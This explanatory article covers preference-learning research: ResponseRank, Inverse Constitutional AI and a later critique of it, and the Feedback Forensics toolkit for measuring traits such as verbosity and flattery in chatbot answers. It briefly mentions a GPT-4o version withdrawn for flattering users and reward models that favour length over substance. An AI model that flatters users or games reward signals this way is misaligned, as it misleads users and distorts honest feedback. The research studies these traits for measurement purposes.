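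With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes exp(g) / (exp(g) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix answers that have a strength signal with answers that don't.

Kaufmann and colleagues also needed a way to check whether a model had learned strength, since a model can predict every choice correctly and still get the sizes of the gaps wrong. Their measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation, takes random pairs of items X and X′ and correlates the true gaps with the predicted ones:

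PDC = Corr( |u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)| )

Here u is the true score and û the predicted one. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about the sizes of the gaps. Doubling all the predicted scores or adding five to each leaves the PDC unchanged. Because the absolute value bars remove the sign, a model that gets every preference backwards can also reach 1, so researchers have to report ordinary accuracy alongside the PDC. They also need the true scores, which are generally available only in artificial data.

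The first tests used such data, with simulated choices and response times. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The advantage was largest when the simulated times were cleanest. A competing method that converted response times into strength by a fixed formula did worse than Bradley–Terry because it didn't allow for differences in speed between groups. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank clearly worse, which confirms that it was using them.

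Kaufmann and his co-authors also trained policies on three simulated walking and swimming tasks and one driving task, using true rewards as the strength signal. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

For human data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, an existing set of text comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, with four labellers judging each pair. They trained reward models on it and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response time, the signal that had motivated the method, performed poorly. They suggest this is because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and write justifications, all of which added to the recorded time. In the simulations, response times had depended on preference strength by design. The Turin paper had warned about this kind of difference between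 simulated and real labellers.

Asking people how strong their preference was didn't help much either. Labellers had marked each preference as slight or clear, and using those marks raised the benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between the four labellers raised the score by 3.0 points, and ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs.

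Some of ResponseRank's improvement on MultiPref's own test questions does not come from strength information. It beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline there even when the strength rankings were random, apparently because the ranking formula reduces memorisation of the training data. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point improvement there is better evidence that strength information helps. Kaufmann and his co-authors tested only reward models on this data and have not yet shown that a language model trained with one gives better answers.

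Measuring agreement can also be expensive. A project that already collects four votes per pair can use their agreement at no extra cost, rather than discard it by keeping only the majority view. A project that asks one person about each pair would have to pay three more, which would cost more than it would save by needing 30% fewer pairs. For the same money, it could ask one person about each of about four times as many pairs. The MultiPref experiment doesn't test which of these two approaches would produce the better reward model.

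## Can the principles behind people's preferences be recovered?

A method like ResponseRank can use comparisons efficiently, but the reward model it produces is a neural network, which nobody can read to find out what it rewards. With Arduin Findeis, his main collaborator on interpreting preferences, Kaufmann has tried to extract readable principles from the same kind of data.

The research starts from constitutional AI, in which developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges texts by it. Those judgements serve as feedback for training.

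*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) poses the inverse problem of finding a constitution that reproduces a given record of people's choices. Findeis, the first author, and Kaufmann, one of two contact authors, wrote it with Hüllermeier, Samuel Albanie and Robert Mullins, and the ICLR conference published it in 2025. Timothy Kostolansky posed a similar problem under the same name in an MIT thesis at about the same time, but did not measure how well a judge could reproduce the choices from the principles.

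In symbols, the task is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p, M(c)), where c has at most n principles

Here p is the set of recorded preferences, M is a language model acting as judge, and M(c) is the set of choices it makes when it follows c. The agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of recorded preferences that the judge reproduces. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

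### Five steps from choices to a constitution

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) searches for such a list in five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees a pair of texts and the recorded choice, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain it. One prompt asks for rules in general. Another asks for rules that pick out bad texts, so that the list can include embarrassing reasons as well as respectable ones.
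2. **Cluster.** Many of the rules are near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups those with similar meanings.
3. **Subsample.** It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for one of the texts or marks the rule as irrelevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

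Suppose there are 65 pairs of responses, and the rule "select the response with more examples" applies to 40 of them. If the rule matches the recorded choice 26 times and contradicts it 14 times, its score is 26 − 14 = 12. A rule about rhyming that applies to only five pairs is still discarded, even if it matches the recorded choice every time, because it covers less than 10% of the data.

Testing and filtering the rules matter most. When Findeis and colleagues selected rules at random instead, accuracy in one experiment fell from 66% to 41%.

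### What the constitutions reproduced

The results below date from 2024 and come from GPT-3.5 Turbo for the artificial data and GPT-4o for the rest. The default judge is the same model choosing the better text without a constitution.

| Data | Pairs tested | With constitution | Default judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, arbitrary tastes | 30 | 87% | 38% |
| Artificial, conventional tastes | 30 | 92% | 100% |
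| Artificial, conventional tastes reversed | 30 | 84% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 68% | 73% |
| AlpacaEval, labels flipped | 65 | 66% | 27% |
| AlpacaEval, labels flipped, larger set | 324 | 61% | 34% |
| Chatbot Arena, one user | 12 | 93% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena, another user | 9 | 94% | 89% |
| PRISM, people who favoured Mistral 7B | 30 | 77% | 58% |
| PRISM, people who disliked Llama 2 7B | 80 | 61% | 57% |

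Only the AlpacaEval rows use pairs that the algorithm had not seen when it built the constitution.

For the artificial data, Findeis and colleagues built each set of 30 pairs from three known rules. The arbitrary tastes were for cats over dogs, lemon ice cream over raspberry, and one colour over another. ICAI recovered these fairly well. (The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the best constitution favours blue and matches 29 of the 30 labels, so the description probably has the colours the wrong way round.)

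AlpacaEval is a set of 648 comparisons of AI answers, with four people judging each pair. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice as the label, built a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others, repeating this six times. With the real labels, the constitution did slightly worse than the default judge, because GPT-4o's judgments already matched most people's preferences. But it gave the researchers a list of principles they could read. The first principle in the best-performing constitution was to prefer the response that "includes redundant information", a quality the labellers were probably not asked to reward.

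They then flipped every label, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. The constitutions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27% to 66% on the smaller set and from 34% to 61% on the larger one, which used 324 pairs to build the constitution and 324 to test it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39% on the smaller set with the same constitutions.

A much simpler method beats this result, which looks like the most impressive in the paper. According to an appendix, a judge that reverses its usual choice gets 72% on the smaller set. The constitution therefore had to convey little more than "pick the worse answer", and some of its principles amount to that, such as one favouring "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the judge, which then picks the worse answer even where none of the principles applies. The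 experiment shows that GPT-4o can judge against its own habits when told to, but it's weak evidence that ICAI can work out the details of what people want.

In an experiment closer to practical use, Findeis and colleagues built one constitution from 100 helpfulness labels and another from 100 harmlessness labels, then tested each on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. Both constitutions beat the default judge, this time with the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

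The evidence for personal constitutions is much weaker. Findeis and colleagues picked two users with different tastes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The personal constitutions improved on the default judge by about one comparison for the first user and, on average, half a comparison for the second. Some of the principles also describe the questions better than the person. One rewards accuracy about the historical timeline of the Beatles, which wouldn't help predict what this user wants from a recipe.

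PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics with people from many countries. Its creators had reported that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. The constitutions suggest that this is because the first group liked concise answers and the second often wanted more detail. Each group's constitution did worse than the default judge on the other group's choices.

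The problem with this explanation is that Mistral won every pair in the first group's data, so any principle that matches Mistral's style will score well, whoever the voters were. Finding out what was distinctive about that region would also require running ICAI on Mistral's wins among all other voters.

### Looking for bias one principle at a time

ICAI seems more useful for finding faults in a dataset. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and tested each on about 13,000 preferences. Testing a principle required only a vote on each pair, not a complete constitution.

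Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM, and the principle applied to about 97% of the pairs in both. On AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs but matched 73% of the choices in those pairs. Some biases depended on the dataset. Putting neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of the relevant choices on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena.

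The labellers may not have had these principles in mind. A principle can match people's choices because it correlates with their real reasons, just as a reward model can learn to favour length instead of care. Findeis and colleagues say this, and add that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. They also warn that a dataset may contain harmful bias that ICAI misses. Their constitutions showed no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities, for instance, but such a bias may affect too few pairs for ICAI to detect.

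### A list of principles is not yet a rule

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) critiques the method. Findeis and Mullins from the original team co-wrote it, but Kaufmann did not. Their main objection is that a list of principles does not specify how to combine them.

Suppose a constitution has three principles, and someone has to choose between answers A and B:

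- Prefer the more accurate answer, which is A.
- Prefer the more detailed answer, which is B.
- Prefer the friendlier answer, which is B.

B wins a majority vote two to one. But suppose the accuracy principle matched 75% of people's choices in the training data and the other two matched 60% each. A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record, so A wins. Both procedures are consistent with the constitution. A language-model judge may use either one or do something else, and the constitution alone does not show which.

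To see how often this matters, Clifford and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and four newer models, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with constitutions of 30 principles. Given the same principles, the language-model judge and a majority vote made the same choice only 73% of the time. The judge reproduced 64.5% of people's choices and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. If so, those preferences account for some of its accuracy.

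They also tried decision trees, which are flow charts that check one principle at a time. These did worse still, at 58.0%, possibly for a mathematical reason. With 29 principles, a tree needs only 59 endpoints to carry out a priority vote, because it can stop at the first principle that applies. For a majority vote, it can't stop until at least 15 principles have agreed, and Clifford and colleagues prove that it then needs at least 16,384 endpoints. That is too many for anyone to read, so a readable tree almost has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

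Even a single principle can be ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. The abstract gives 73%, which is the figure for an improved method described below. Clifford and colleagues see this as a failure of principles to transfer between models, but a single model asked twice agreed with itself only about 80% of the time, so most of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same model. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, also lowers the average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other 80% of the time, and stronger models might agree more often.

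Their improved method, ICAI+, tests candidate principles early on a small sample and discards the poor ones. It then uses a language model to rewrite the mediocre ones, based on examples where they succeed and fail.

| Measure | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the judge and the majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
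| Agreement between two models on a principle's vote | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The gains are modest, but the majority vote now comes within a point of the judge, which matters because anyone can check a majority vote by counting. However, the principles have become harder to read. One is to prefer the answer whose key facts are the most accurate and complete, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This principle includes its own rule for settling conflicts, but it also comes close to an instruction to choose the better answer.

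The critique most weakens the claim that high reconstruction accuracy shows that a constitution explains the data, because the accuracy depends on both the constitution and the judge. The original formula already included the judge, as M, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the flipped labels showed how much the choice of judge could matter.

It also weakens a more tentative claim by Findeis and colleagues, that one of GPT-4o's constitutions might capture general concepts. They based this on a test in which two Claude 3 models, given the constitution, scored 59% and 60% on the flipped labels, against 70% for GPT-4o. The claim is now hard to accept without further tests, because a judge can easily guess that it should pick the worse answer and models often disagree about individual principles.

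Other parts of the critique confirm caveats in the original paper. Findeis and colleagues had written that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and is rarely unique. Clifford and colleagues illustrate the lack of uniqueness with constitutions that DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini generated on PRISM. These reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices, yet one emphasised understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while the other included advice on managing cash flow and more detailed cleaning steps.

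### Measuring personality with Feedback Forensics

Nine months before the critique, Findeis and Kaufmann had released a tool that avoids the problem of combining principles by measuring each one separately. They built it partly because OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for flattering users too much. Ordinary tests of knowledge and coding don't measure such traits. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that measures them, with a standard list of 40 traits such as politeness, verbosity and emoji use. Users can also have ICAI propose new traits.

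For each pair of answers, a language model decides which one shows more of a trait, or that the trait doesn't apply. The toolkit then compares these decisions with people's choices:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs to which the trait applies, and agreement is the share of those pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait. The result ranges from −1, when people always reject the trait, to 1, when they always choose it.

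In a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17. Since it applied to 71% of the pairs, this implies that people chose the more structured answer in about 62% of them. Weighting by relevance, the share of pairs a principle applies to, changes the ranking a lot. In the 70 pairs where one answer was more offensive, people chose that answer about 87% of the time, but the strength is only 0.005 because such pairs are so rare.

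Arena users also favoured answers that were more verbose (0.16), more factually correct (0.11) and more confident (0.10). They tended to reject answers that admitted limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). Their tastes varied with the task, however. They preferred longer song lyrics but shorter professional emails.

In MultiPref, the dataset on which Kaufmann later tested ResponseRank, the preference for verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among other crowdworkers and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI labeller may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do. If so, replacing human labellers with AI would somewhat worsen a bias towards length.

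The same measure can describe a model if the model's answers replace the ones people chose. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was far more verbose than the public one (0.97) and used far more bold and italic text (0.96). Arena voters reward length and formatting, so one would expect these differences in a model tuned to win their votes, but the measurements can't show what Meta intended.

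In 2026, Findeis and colleagues added newer models, all since superseded. They compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with GPT-4o's:

| Model | More verbose | More bold and italics | Compliments the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
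| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

Google's models largely stopped complimenting users on their questions between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, while OpenAI's became much terser after GPT-5 Chat. A developer could use a table like this to catch an unplanned change before release.

The numbers are more reliable for some traits than others. To check the language model's decisions, two authors judged 101 comparisons on ten traits without seeing its answers. When both they and the model considered a trait relevant, their judgments matched the model's 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually correct. Arena voters' apparent preference for accuracy is therefore less certain than their preference for length.

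Gemini 2.5 Flash made the decisions behind all these figures, so Findeis and colleagues repeated the model comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. The strength of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verbosity hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.75. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more polite than GPT-4o according to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.47) and less polite according to Claude (−0.22). Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Flash favours its own family or the two models interpret politeness differently. They recommend checking such differences with a second model from another developer.
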